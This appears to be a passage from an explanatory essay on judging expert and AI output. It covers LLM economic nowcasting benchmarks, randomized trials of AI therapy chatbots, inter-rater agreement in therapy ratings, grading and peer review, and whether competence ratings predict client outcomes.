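For the economist, suppose that every article contains one call that proves right or wrong, such as whether inflation will rise or fall. A guesser is right half the time and a skilled forecaster 60% of the time. A pension fund wants to tell them apart with a test that mistakes a guesser for somebody with unusual results, good or bad, only 5% of the time, and that recognises a true 60% forecaster four times out of five. The standard formula gives:

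*n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194 calls*

At one article a fortnight, that takes nearly seven and a half years. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would need only about 47 predictions, or just under two years, but few people can predict the economy that accurately.

The forecasts also have to be independent. If 20 articles in a row depend on the delay in official rent figures, their forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together, so they count as far fewer than 20 separate forecasts. Beating guesswork is also a low standard, because the fund can already read other economists' forecasts. It needs to know whether this author improves on them, which is harder to show.

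### Language models against economists

A language model can write 194 forecasts in an afternoon, but they can't be scored until the results are known. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the wait by testing "nowcasts", which estimate a figure for the current or just-finished period before its official release. Its benchmark, LiveMacroEval, covers 16 US indicators of output, prices, jobs and housing. The test has to be live because models may have memorised past figures in training.

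Four models with web search produced a new estimate every hour for weeks to months until each release. They were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, all since superseded. The target months ran from November 2025 to March 2026. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' estimates with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists, nowcasts from five regional US Federal Reserve banks, and a simple statistical extrapolation of each series.

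Raw errors are hard to add up across indicators, because one is in thousands of jobs and another in percentage points of inflation. Zhao and colleagues therefore weighted each indicator by its effect on the stock market. From historical data they estimated how far share prices move when a release differs from the economists' consensus. They then worked out what move each model's nowcast implied and compared it with the actual move, from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after:

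*score = (consensus's squared error − model's squared error) / (consensus's squared error + model's squared error)*

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus, and +1 would mean it predicted the market's reaction perfectly. GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring +0.004. The other three scored modestly below the consensus, and the smaller Qwen3 did no better than the statistical extrapolation. The models did well on production and housing and badly on prices. Two inflation measures and retail sales made up 87% of the average model's shortfall.

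A second score came from simulated bets of one dollar an hour at the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. On economic growth, all four models made money and three beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast beat all four. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every model.

There is less evidence here than the number of bets suggests. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on a single growth figure, all settled by the same release. Sixteen indicators over five months give at most 80 figures to predict, and several of these move together. Zhao and colleagues name the small number of releases as a main limitation and say that more will come only with time.

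In July and August 2026 they tested different ways of organising the same Claude model. A single copy scored −0.080, while a team in which one copy coordinated, another researched and a third verified scored +0.020. The team predicted smaller departures from the consensus and got their direction right 54% of the time, against 38% for the single model. Staying close to the economists evidently helps a model to match them, but such forecasts add little for a reader who already has the consensus.

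LiveMacroEval does not grade the models' reasoning. It instructs them to think silently and return one line of numbers with no explanation. Zhao and colleagues did inspect some of GPT-5's reasoning separately, but neither score depends on it. They also describe how GPT-5's estimate of consumer price inflation for March 2026 jumped from about 2.7% to about 3% on 8 April, a day with an unexpectedly large fall in US petrol stocks and central bank minutes containing a warning about inflation. The timing and size of the jump both fit that news. But a model that understood how petrol affects the index would get the same score as one that had found the number in a news story. This method tests only the forecast layer of the article about rents, and over weeks instead of a year.

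### Trials of AI therapy

A chatbot developer can collect outcomes faster than a single therapist, because one chatbot can treat hundreds of people at once. If the developer randomly assigns people to the chatbot or a comparison group, natural recovery, regression to the mean and outside events should affect both groups about equally, and any remaining difference in outcomes is evidence of the chatbot's effect.

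The best-known trial of this kind tested Therabot, a language-model chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The Therabot group used the chatbot for about six hours on average. Their symptoms fell significantly more than the waiting group's at both four and eight weeks, and they rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

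Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about eating. These are changes among Therabot users, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Heinz and colleagues call for trials against an active alternative, since a waiting list controls for time but not for attention or the expectation of getting better. Replication Index found that trials comparing ordinary psychotherapy with a waiting list report benefits about 0.23 standard deviations larger than trials comparing it with usual care.

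Later trials have used harder comparisons, with mixed results. Shoshani and colleagues analysed data from 995 students and found that after 12 weeks Kai had reduced anxiety by about two GAD-7 points more than either group therapy or the waiting list. Kai also reduced depression more than the waiting list did, but not clearly more than group therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. Over three weeks, both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 scores by a little under half a standard deviation relative to no chatbot, with no significant difference between them. With only 147 participants, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the therapy chatbot, but it provides no evidence that the therapeutic design caused the improvement.

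Other trials found no clear benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one in which 400 pregnant women and new mothers received either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. After a year, the two groups' PHQ-9 depression scores differed by 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance. In Hlynsson and colleagues' trial, neither AI therapy did significantly better than a waiting list after four weeks, though the psychodynamic one did a month later.

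*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression and practically none for anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from prepared replies, so the average is weak evidence about systems built on language models.

Outcome data are much easier to misread without random assignment. Limbic reports a recovery rate of 51.7% among the users with the most exposure to its clinical reasoning software and 32.8% among those with less. But people who are already improving may keep using an app for longer, and people who aren't may give up. Either would produce such a gap even if the software had no effect.

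Good trials are also slow compared with the pace at which AI models are replaced. Hlynsson and colleagues recruited participants in April 2025 and published in June 2026, and by then the model behind both their therapies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was several generations old. They also could not have traced the results to particular conversations, because encryption kept them from reading the messages. In the Therabot trial, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, including medical advice. The average improvement of 51% does not show that those 13 responses occurred, so a developer who wants to prevent similar ones needs someone to judge the conversations themselves.

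## How far expert judges agree

Outcomes are known late and are weak evidence of the quality of a single session or article, so graders usually ask experts instead. This works only if it makes little difference which expert they ask. If one supervisor would pass the session about the friends and another, equally experienced, would fail it, the therapist's grade depends partly on who marked it. Researchers have measured how much grades depend on the judge by having several judges separately assess the same recordings, essays and papers.

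### Ranking alike and scoring alike

*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same output agree. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs and not from raters or error:

*ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance from raters and error)*

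The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if all raters agree on the score for each session, and 0 if scores depend only on the rater and chance. *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools* (Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson, 2019) follows the convention that values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

An ordinary correlation is more lenient because it only measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. The table below shows invented scores from three raters for five sessions on the CTRS, where 40 is a pass.

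| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 30 | 40 | 34 |
| Session 2 | 35 | 45 | 32 |
| Session 3 | 40 | 50 | 43 |
| Session 4 | 45 | 55 | 41 |
| Session 5 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Correlation with A | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| ICC with A | | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Kappa with A (pass or fail) | | 0 | 1 |

B ranks the sessions exactly as A does but gives each of them ten points more, so the correlation is perfect and the ICC is only 0.56. C puts two pairs of sessions in a different order from A, but never differs by more than four points. (Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in strictness. The one here, which Roth and colleagues also use, counts them.)

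The last row is *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement on categories such as pass and fail. Two raters who both pass nearly everybody will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention, so kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A and B agree on three sessions out of five, or 60%. But B passes all five and A passes three, so they would agree just as often if A picked those three at random, and kappa is 0.

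The right measure of agreement depends on how the grader will use the scores. When a developer has one rater score two chatbots, raters need to agree only on the ranking. When a training course has a pass mark, they need to agree on the scores themselves. The same is true when a study gives each session to a different rater, because otherwise a strict rater's sessions would look worse than they were.

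### Six tutors and 25 recordings

Roth and colleagues tested agreement under roughly the conditions of everyday marking. Their raters were six clinical psychologists who taught on a one-year CBT diploma in England and regularly marked trainees' sessions. All six watched the same 25 video recordings, each about 50 minutes long, without seeing one another's ratings. The recordings showed 14 trainees treating patients with depression or anxiety disorders.

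The tutors used the CTS-R and two new scales from University College London, one for CBT techniques and one for general skills such as building an alliance. They knew the CTS-R well and met yearly to keep their marking consistent. For the new scales, they had only an introductory meeting and another after ten recordings, because the designers meant these scales to work without long training.

| Scale | ICC, all six raters | 95% confidence interval | ICC without one outlying rater |
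|---|---|---|---|
| CTS-R | 0.424 | 0.260–0.621 | 0.516 |
| UCL scale for CBT techniques | 0.394 | 0.228–0.598 | 0.476 |
| UCL scale for general skills | 0.272 | 0.126–0.478 | 0.346 |

All three results for the full group are poor by the usual convention. The raters ranked the sessions differently, so differences in strictness don't fully explain their disagreement. On the CTS-R, the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.44, and on the general skills scale one pair had a slightly negative correlation.

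Suppose that CTS-R totals, which run from 0 to 72, have a standard deviation of 8 points. An ICC of 0.424 would then leave 57.6% of the variance to raters and error, or a standard deviation of about 6 points (8 × √0.576). If a trainee's session would average 40 across a large pool of raters, four points above the pass mark, and the errors follow a normal distribution, about one rater in four would fail it.

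Agreement may look worse in this study than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. One rater, a temporary staff member who had not gone through the course's marker training and checks, agreed poorly with everyone else on all three scales. Roth and colleagues decided to recalculate without her only after seeing the data, and the CTS-R still barely reached the moderate range. The therapists were also all trainees, so their sessions probably differed less in quality than those of therapists in general. The ICC is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between sessions, so it falls when sessions differ less, even if the raters are just as careful. With twice as much variance between sessions and the same amount of error, the CTS-R figure would have been 0.60.

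Roth and colleagues also asked the raters to explain their scores and held a joint session in which they compared ratings. Three reasons for the discrepancies emerged:

- **Uneven sessions.** A therapist might use a skill well at one point and badly at another. Some raters averaged the two, while others scored the best or the worst example.
- **Good technique on the wrong material.** A therapist might set up an exercise skilfully but apply it to a thought that was not central to the client's problems. Some raters gave a low score because the content was misjudged, and others a high one because the technique was sound.
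- **Missed themes.** One rater sometimes noticed an important issue that the therapist had failed to take up and the other raters had not noticed either, and marked the therapist's techniques down accordingly.

All three could happen with the session about the friends. Suppose the therapist examines the belief about being a burden with well-chosen questions, but the client has mentioned in passing that they no longer see any point in going to work. A rater who caught the remark might think the half hour on the friends was a mistake, while one who missed it could score guided discovery at 5.

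Agreement between raters varies widely in earlier studies of the CTS family of scales. Roth and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies by Loades and Armstrong, in which ICCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, with a median of 0.65. The high figures tend to come from raters who have worked together. In one trial of treatments for depression, two raters from the research team reached an ICC of 0.94, but adding an outside expert as a third rater lowered it to 0.47. If an ICC for three raters is roughly the average over the three pairs, the outsider agreed with each of the insiders at only about 0.24. In another comparison, two outside assessors, chosen for their expertise and independence, showed almost no agreement with each other or with an internal rater (0.01 to 0.08).

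In a less formal exercise by the Beck Institute, 45 clinicians watched a session together and gave it nearly 45 different CTRS scores. If these were whole-number totals and about 40 of them were distinct, they must have spanned at least 39 of the scale's 66 points, so some clinicians would have passed the therapist comfortably and others would have failed the therapist outright. One session isn't enough to calculate an ICC, which compares the spread among raters with the differences between sessions.

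The institute expects its revised scale, the CTRS-R, to remove much of the subjectivity, but its announcement does not include a repeat of the exercise with the new scale. The CTRS-R allows only 34 different totals, compared with 67 on the old scale, so in a repeat, 45 raters would give the same total more often even if their judgments were no more alike.

### Essays, law exams and submitted papers

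Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers came from six fields: English teaching, social science, natural science, writing and editing, law, and business. On a scale of nine grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. The researchers let the readers use their own standards to find out how they differed, so the results show how educated people grade when nobody coordinates them.

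Experts agree somewhat more closely on law exams, perhaps because an answer has to get identifiable points of law right. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) put the same one-hour question into the contracts exams of 16 American law schools and had the professors grade 80 of the answers on a five-point scale. The ICC was 0.58. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) reports 0.63 for three reviewers of newer German case solutions.

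These figures still allow large differences between grades for a single script. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"), Hufeld had 23 graders mark 15 student answers to a mock exam in administrative law. Each answer received 15 or 16 grades, and the graders had a model solution. On the German scale of 0 to 18 points, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average, and only 42% of grades could be expected to fall within one point of the answer's mean.

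Refereeing at economics journals is the closest of these cases to judging the article about rents. Welch (2014), in *Referee Recommendations*, analysed eight prominent economics and finance journals and a finance conference, and found that recommendations depended about twice as much on factors specific to the referee as on what the referees had in common. Some referees were more generous than others, but they also often disagreed about which papers were better. Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer, citing Welch's data, put the correlation between referees' recommendations at the conference at only 0.28. Campbell (2017) cites Welch's finding that referees recommended "must accept" 3.8% of the time overall, and 7.7% of the time when another referee of the same paper had done so. A referee is thus about twice as likely to recommend "must accept" when another has, but will still usually be less enthusiastic.

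Two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, measured the effect on decisions. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. They therefore agreed on 74% of the papers, which sounds respectable. But each committee rejected about three quarters of what it saw, so they would have agreed on 61% by chance:

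*kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33*

One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, and kappa works out at 0.34. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

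The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A developer comparing strong models may have the same problem, because experts who agree to reject a rambling, inaccurate article may still disagree about which of two competent ones is better.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, would disagree on 20–25% of papers. Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement between 2017 and 2025, although submissions grew about 24-fold, so overworked or inexperienced referees are probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

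### How many raters it takes

Averaging several raters' scores reduces the influence of each of them, just as averaging over 76 clients reduced the influence of each client on a therapist's results. For *k* raters, the standard way of writing this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

*reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)*

For the CTS-R, with a single-rater ICC of 0.424, two raters give:

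*2 × 0.424 / (1 + 0.424) ≈ 0.60*

Reliability is 0.79 with five raters and 0.82 with six, so a course that wanted 0.8 would need six tutors for every session. Each tutor has to watch all 50 minutes, so one grade takes five hours of expert time. The table shows the formula's results for the other figures.

| What the experts judged | One rater | Average of two | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
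| Therapy sessions, UCL general skills scale | 0.27 | 0.43 | 11 |
| Papers at a finance conference | 0.28 | 0.44 | 11 |
| Student essays, readers from six fields | 0.31 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Therapy sessions, CTS-R | 0.42 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Law exam answers, American professors | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Therapy sessions, median of earlier studies | 0.65 | 0.79 | 3 |

The rows for papers and essays are based on correlations, which ignore differences in strictness, so the true numbers are probably higher unless someone adjusts for strict and lenient raters. Averaging across raters can still work very well. Klein and Hart report a reliability of 0.96 for the mean grade of all their professors, as the formula predicts for 16 raters whose grades correlate at 0.58.

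The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and the NeurIPS data suggest what happens when they are not. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score in 2014 as a sum:

*score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general strictness + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper*

The estimated variances were 1.28 for the part of the score common to all reviewers, 0.24 for differences in strictness, and 1.27 for the remaining disagreement. Once the organisers had corrected for strictness, the common part made up about half of the variation, which gives a single reviewer's score a reliability of 0.50. With at least three reviewers per committee, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' average scores, but the actual correlation was 0.55.

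A plausible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, which brings their scores closer together than strangers' scores would be. Huang's estimate had a similar problem. It put disagreement between two committees of four at 21.9%, but the real committees of 2021 disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn. Huang points out that reviewers' scores converge during discussion, and that the model wrongly counts this convergence as shared recognition of quality. Likewise, three supervisors who discuss a session before scoring it should not count as three independent raters.

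### Error or a legitimate difference of view

Averaging raters' scores makes sense if each output has a true score and the raters miss it by varying amounts. But the intraclass correlation (ICC) can't show whether this is so, because carelessness and considered disagreement both lower it.

Judges sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the people in charge of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had overlooked. An economist who misses that the author misquoted the rent index makes the same kind of mistake, as does a therapy rater who misses the remark about going to work. More raters help catch such mistakes, but averaging their scores is a poor way to use them, because if one referee in five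 spots a fatal error, the other four should change their minds.

In 48% of responses to the 2021 survey, the paper was a borderline case that could have gone either way. In 45%, respondents stood by their own committee's decision after reading the opposing reviews, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that stubbornness may account for part of the 45%. But even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time when they ranked the papers they had written together.

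Roth and colleagues' raters also differed for reasons that extra care would not remove. The instructions did not say whether to average a therapist's good and bad moments, which a rule could settle. But the raters also disagreed about what competence is, for example over whether a skilful exercise on an unimportant thought deserves a high score. Roth and colleagues call such differing ratings legitimate. Diederich and colleagues found that the systematic differences among their 53 readers reflected five "schools of thought" about good writing, alongside a substantial core of agreement and a great deal of random or personal variation.

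Averaging scores across schools of thought can destroy information. Suppose a bond investor gives an article about rents 8 out of 10 because it identifies the risk that matters to their fund, and an academic referee gives it 2 because it doesn't rule out other causes. The average is 5, the same as for a dull article that both think mediocre, but the investor would much rather read the one about rents.

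German examination law allows two examiners to give the same script different grades. Each may set their own standards for a task, as long as they apply them equally to every script. However, Nagl explains that an examiner must not mark a defensible and well-argued answer as wrong, even if it departs from the model solution.

*Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, estimates the probability that a school exam candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one a senior examiner would have given. The probability ranges from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The title of HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, which rests on the same data, counts any grade other than the definitive one as wrong. Ofqual, however, notes that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark,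 and that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if the calculation allowed for this. The gap between mathematics and English suggests that the type of work affects agreement at least as much as the markers' diligence does.

Having raters score the same work again some months later would help to separate the two explanations. If a supervisor who gave the session 44 gives it 44 again, while a colleague gives it 33 both times, they hold stable but different views. If each rater's own scores shift by about ten points, much of their disagreement is noise. Roth and colleagues had no repeat ratings, so we don't know how much of the low ICC on the CTS-R comes from noise and how much from stable differences of view.

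### What training raters together achieves and conceals

Joint training usually raises agreement. In *Competence Ratings in Psychotherapy Training*, Paunov, Weck and colleagues (2024) had two experienced therapists and four psychology students rate 359 videos of role-plays with actors simulating depression. ICCs on the Cognitive Therapy Scale ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. Students who received regular supervision agreed with the experts at 0.71 to 0.86 across the study's measures. The result suggests that raters can score consistently without years of clinical experience, though Paunov and colleagues limit their conclusion to role-plays, which are more uniform than real sessions. In law, Nagl describes a mock exam in which the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one.

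This consistency is valuable in a clinical trial because raters who agree on what a 4 for homework looks like can tell whether therapists in one arm set homework better than those in the other. Goldberg and colleagues required raters to match reference scores on five recordings in a row, which serves this purpose. Training also removes pointless differences between raters, such as whether they average a therapist's good and bad moments.

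But raters who train together also learn to settle disputed questions in the same way, so their agreement no longer reflects the dispute. If one team decides during training that a skilful exercise on a minor thought earns a 5 and another decides that it earns a 2, each could report an ICC above 0.9, even though the same therapist could pass with one team and fail with the other. This could explain why an outside expert, who was highly experienced in CBT but had not been part of the team, brought the depression trial's figure down from 0.94 to 0.47.

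A high ICC within a team therefore mostly shows that its members apply the same standard, whatever that standard is. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but have little to do with merit. They also argue that if judges will make mistakes anyway, some variety in the mistakes can be useful, because then the same type of paper doesn't lose out every time. An unorthodox article on inflation has some chance of acceptance with five editors who judge independently, but possibly none if all five use a checklist that penalises it.

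Roth and colleagues conclude that ratings like theirs are good enough for feedback, since a trainee can benefit from a supervisor's comments even if another supervisor would have chosen different ones. They want further safeguards for deciding who qualifies, such as two markers working blind, external examiners and reports from supervisors. A research team can test its standard by having an outsider rate some of the sessions, as the trial in paediatric epilepsy clinics did with 30 of its 251. Agreement with that outsider is more informative than agreement within the team, though the outsider and the team may still share a mistaken idea of what helps clients.

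## Whether expert ratings measure what matters

*Validity* is how well a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. Agreement among raters does not guarantee it. If a clinic graded sessions by how many minutes the client talked, two raters with stopwatches would reach an ICC close to 1. But a session in which the client went over the unanswered message for 40 minutes while the therapist nodded would score higher than the one in which they examined the evidence.

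Poor agreement does limit validity, because random error in a score can't predict anything. The highest correlation we can expect between a rating and an outcome is:

*highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure)*

The CTS-R had a reliability of 0.424 among the six English tutors. If we assume that a symptom questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation between CTS-R ratings and questionnaire scores could be no higher than √(0.424 × 0.8) ≈ 0.58, even if the therapist's competence alone decided who recovered.

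Nobody can observe competence directly, so researchers mostly test a rating's validity by whether it predicts something people care about, such as the client's symptoms at the end of treatment. If it doesn't, the raters may have failed to measure competence, or competence may do little for clients. Young and Beck told CTRS raters to disregard whether the client changed, so in principle their scale could measure competence well without predicting recovery. Training courses and health services need the scale to measure competence and predict recovery.

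### What ratings of sessions predict

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies and found an average correlation with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence. Neither differed significantly from zero. One explanation they offer is that adherence and competence play little role in relieving symptoms, but the studies varied too much for the averages to show whether this is right. Competence predicted outcome better in studies of depression and in studies that did not control for the therapeutic alliance.

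Twelve years later, *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) analysed 62 studies in which trained observers had rated real sessions. It separated studies that took account of which therapist treated which client ("hierarchical") from those that did not. The distinction matters because if a therapist with 20 clients is unusually warm, all 20 may benefit from the warmth, so their outcomes are not 20 independent tests of the therapist's competence.

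| What observers rated | Kind of study | Samples | Correlation with outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Non-hierarchical | 37 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Adherence | Hierarchical | 8 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
| Competence | Non-hierarchical | 32 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Competence | Hierarchical | 7 | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| Fidelity ("integrity") | Non-hierarchical | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
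| Fidelity ("integrity") | Hierarchical | 3 | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.43 |

Adherence again did not reliably predict outcomes, and competence did so only in the non-hierarchical studies. The hierarchical studies included just 517 patients, and their confidence interval contains both zero and 0.17, so they don't rule out the larger figure. The results for fidelity look better, but they come from only seven samples, and the studies defined fidelity inconsistently.

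Power and colleagues suggest that newer studies find more of a link between therapists' competence and outcomes because they use validated scales, whereas some older ones simply counted particular techniques. The correlation also varied with the problem being treated. It was 0.34 for anxiety disorders and negative for addiction. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis of seven CBT studies, in which the correlation was 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. Scales like the CTRS may therefore predict outcomes best for the problems and the therapy that Beck designed them for.

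Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one measure accounts for in the other. For 0.17 that is 0.029, or about 3%. If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, we can also ask how often the higher-rated of two randomly chosen treatments has the better outcome:

*probability = 0.5 + arcsin(0.17)/π ≈ 0.55*

A supervisor who predicted recovery from competence ratings would thus be right 55% of the time, against 50% for someone tossing a coin.

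*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same link in two ordinary outpatient clinics in Stockholm. Before seeing any study patients, 29 therapists each conducted a 45-minute session with an actor playing someone with panic disorder and depression. Raters gave them an average CTS-R score of 40.5 out of 72, and 76% reached the pass mark of 36. The 85 patients improved substantially, by 0.80 to 1.36 standard deviations depending on the measure, but those whose therapists were rated more competent did not improve more. Adherence made no meaningful difference either.

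This null result is weak evidence. A study needs about 270 independent patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, and only 23 of the therapists treated anybody in this one. Bergvall and colleagues themselves call it underpowered. They also found no link between alliance and outcome, although much larger bodies of data show one. Scores from role-plays may also be a poor guide to real sessions, since the two studies that have compared them found only a weak association.

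In the Stockholm data, adherence ratings depended heavily on who gave them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for therapists' use of summaries during sessions was 3.32 from patients, 1.91 from the therapists themselves, and 0.83 from expert observers, who heard only the fifth session. Patients may have counted ordinary conversational remarks that the experts did not consider proper CBT summaries.

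### Alliance predicts better

The best-established predictor of outcome is the alliance, which clients usually rate on questionnaires with items such as "My therapist and I respect each other". In *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found that alliance and outcome had a correlation of 0.278, equivalent to 7.7% of the variance in outcome. By the same calculation as before, of two treatments, the one with the better alliance would have the better outcome 59% of the time. The correlation was almost the same for internet-based therapy (0.275, from 23 studies), and earlier meta-analyses had found correlations between 0.21 and 0.29.

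*Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* tested whether something else explains the link between alliance and outcome. Across 60 samples, the correlation stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 whether or not researchers adjusted for clients' initial condition or for processes such as the therapist's adherence and competence. Clients' confidence in the therapist predicts outcome at least as well. *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes*, a later meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.35, though from only ten samples with 1,161 participants.

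A short client questionnaire therefore seems to predict outcomes better than an expert's score for a whole recorded session. But the comparison favours the client's ratings, because the same client often fills in both the alliance questionnaire and the symptom questionnaire. A client who is in a good mood, or who wants to please the therapist, may answer both more favourably. This can't be the whole explanation, because Flückiger and colleagues found that the relation between alliance and outcome held whoever rated the alliance.

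### Why competence ratings predict so little

Unreliable ratings weaken any real link. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were free of random error:

*corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure)*

With the reliabilities assumed above:

*0.17 / √(0.424 × 0.8) ≈ 0.29*

The corrected correlation of 0.29 explains 8.5% of the variance instead of 3%, about the same as the uncorrected figure for alliance. The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability of the ratings. Research teams that train together often report a reliability of about 0.85, which would give a corrected correlation of only 0.21. The correction also makes little difference for adherence, because its correlation is close to zero and stays there when multiplied by 1.7. Adding raters would test whether noise in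 the ratings is hiding a stronger correlation. If the true correlation is 0.29, averaging the scores of six tutors should raise the observed one from 0.17 to about 0.24. If it stays at 0.17, noise in the ratings isn't the reason it is low.

A narrow range of skill has a similar effect. Clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, so few very bad ones remain. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for young people with anxiety, every therapist's average was above the minimum that the researchers considered adequate. If therapists in general vary *u* times as much as those in the study, the correlation among therapists in general is:

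*r(general) = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))*

For *r* = 0.17 and twice the spread (*u* = 2), the correlation rises to 0.33. This assumes that an extra point on the competence scale goes with the same difference in outcome anywhere on the scale, but competence may matter mainly at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relation between competence and outcome, although the top tenth of therapists had the best results and the bottom tenth the worst. Most therapists in between may be good enough. To test this, researchers would need to include therapists with little training in CBT.

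Therapists also adapt to their clients, which can hide the benefit of the techniques they use. In the invented cases below, the number of techniques a therapist uses is unrelated to how much the client improves, yet each extra technique helps the second client.

| Client | Techniques used | Actual fall in PHQ-9 score | Fall if the therapist had used only three techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering quickly | 3 | 6 points | 6 points |
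| Badly stuck | 6 | 6 points | 3 points |

Adaptation can also lower an adherence score for good reasons. If the client is crying about the unanswered message, a therapist who puts off the homework review departs from the manual and may be right to do so. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) argues that training should reward this responsiveness. It cites evidence that rigid adherence can harm clients, and a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in outcome between therapies that followed a manual and those that didn't. The meta-analysis result is ambiguous, because it would also be expected if techniques made no difference. Researchers could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning how much of a technique therapists use, so that the client's difficulties no longer influence the amount.

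The correlation between alliance and outcome may overstate the effect of alliance, because patients who already feel better may come to like their therapist more. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) examined the order of events in 17 datasets with 5,350 patients. It compared each patient's ratings with that patient's own average over the first seven sessions, so the results don't reflect some patients being more cheerful than others. When the alliance was one standard deviation better than usual for a patient, symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower. When symptoms were one standard deviation worse than usual before a session, the alliance rating after it was 0.148 standard deviations lower.

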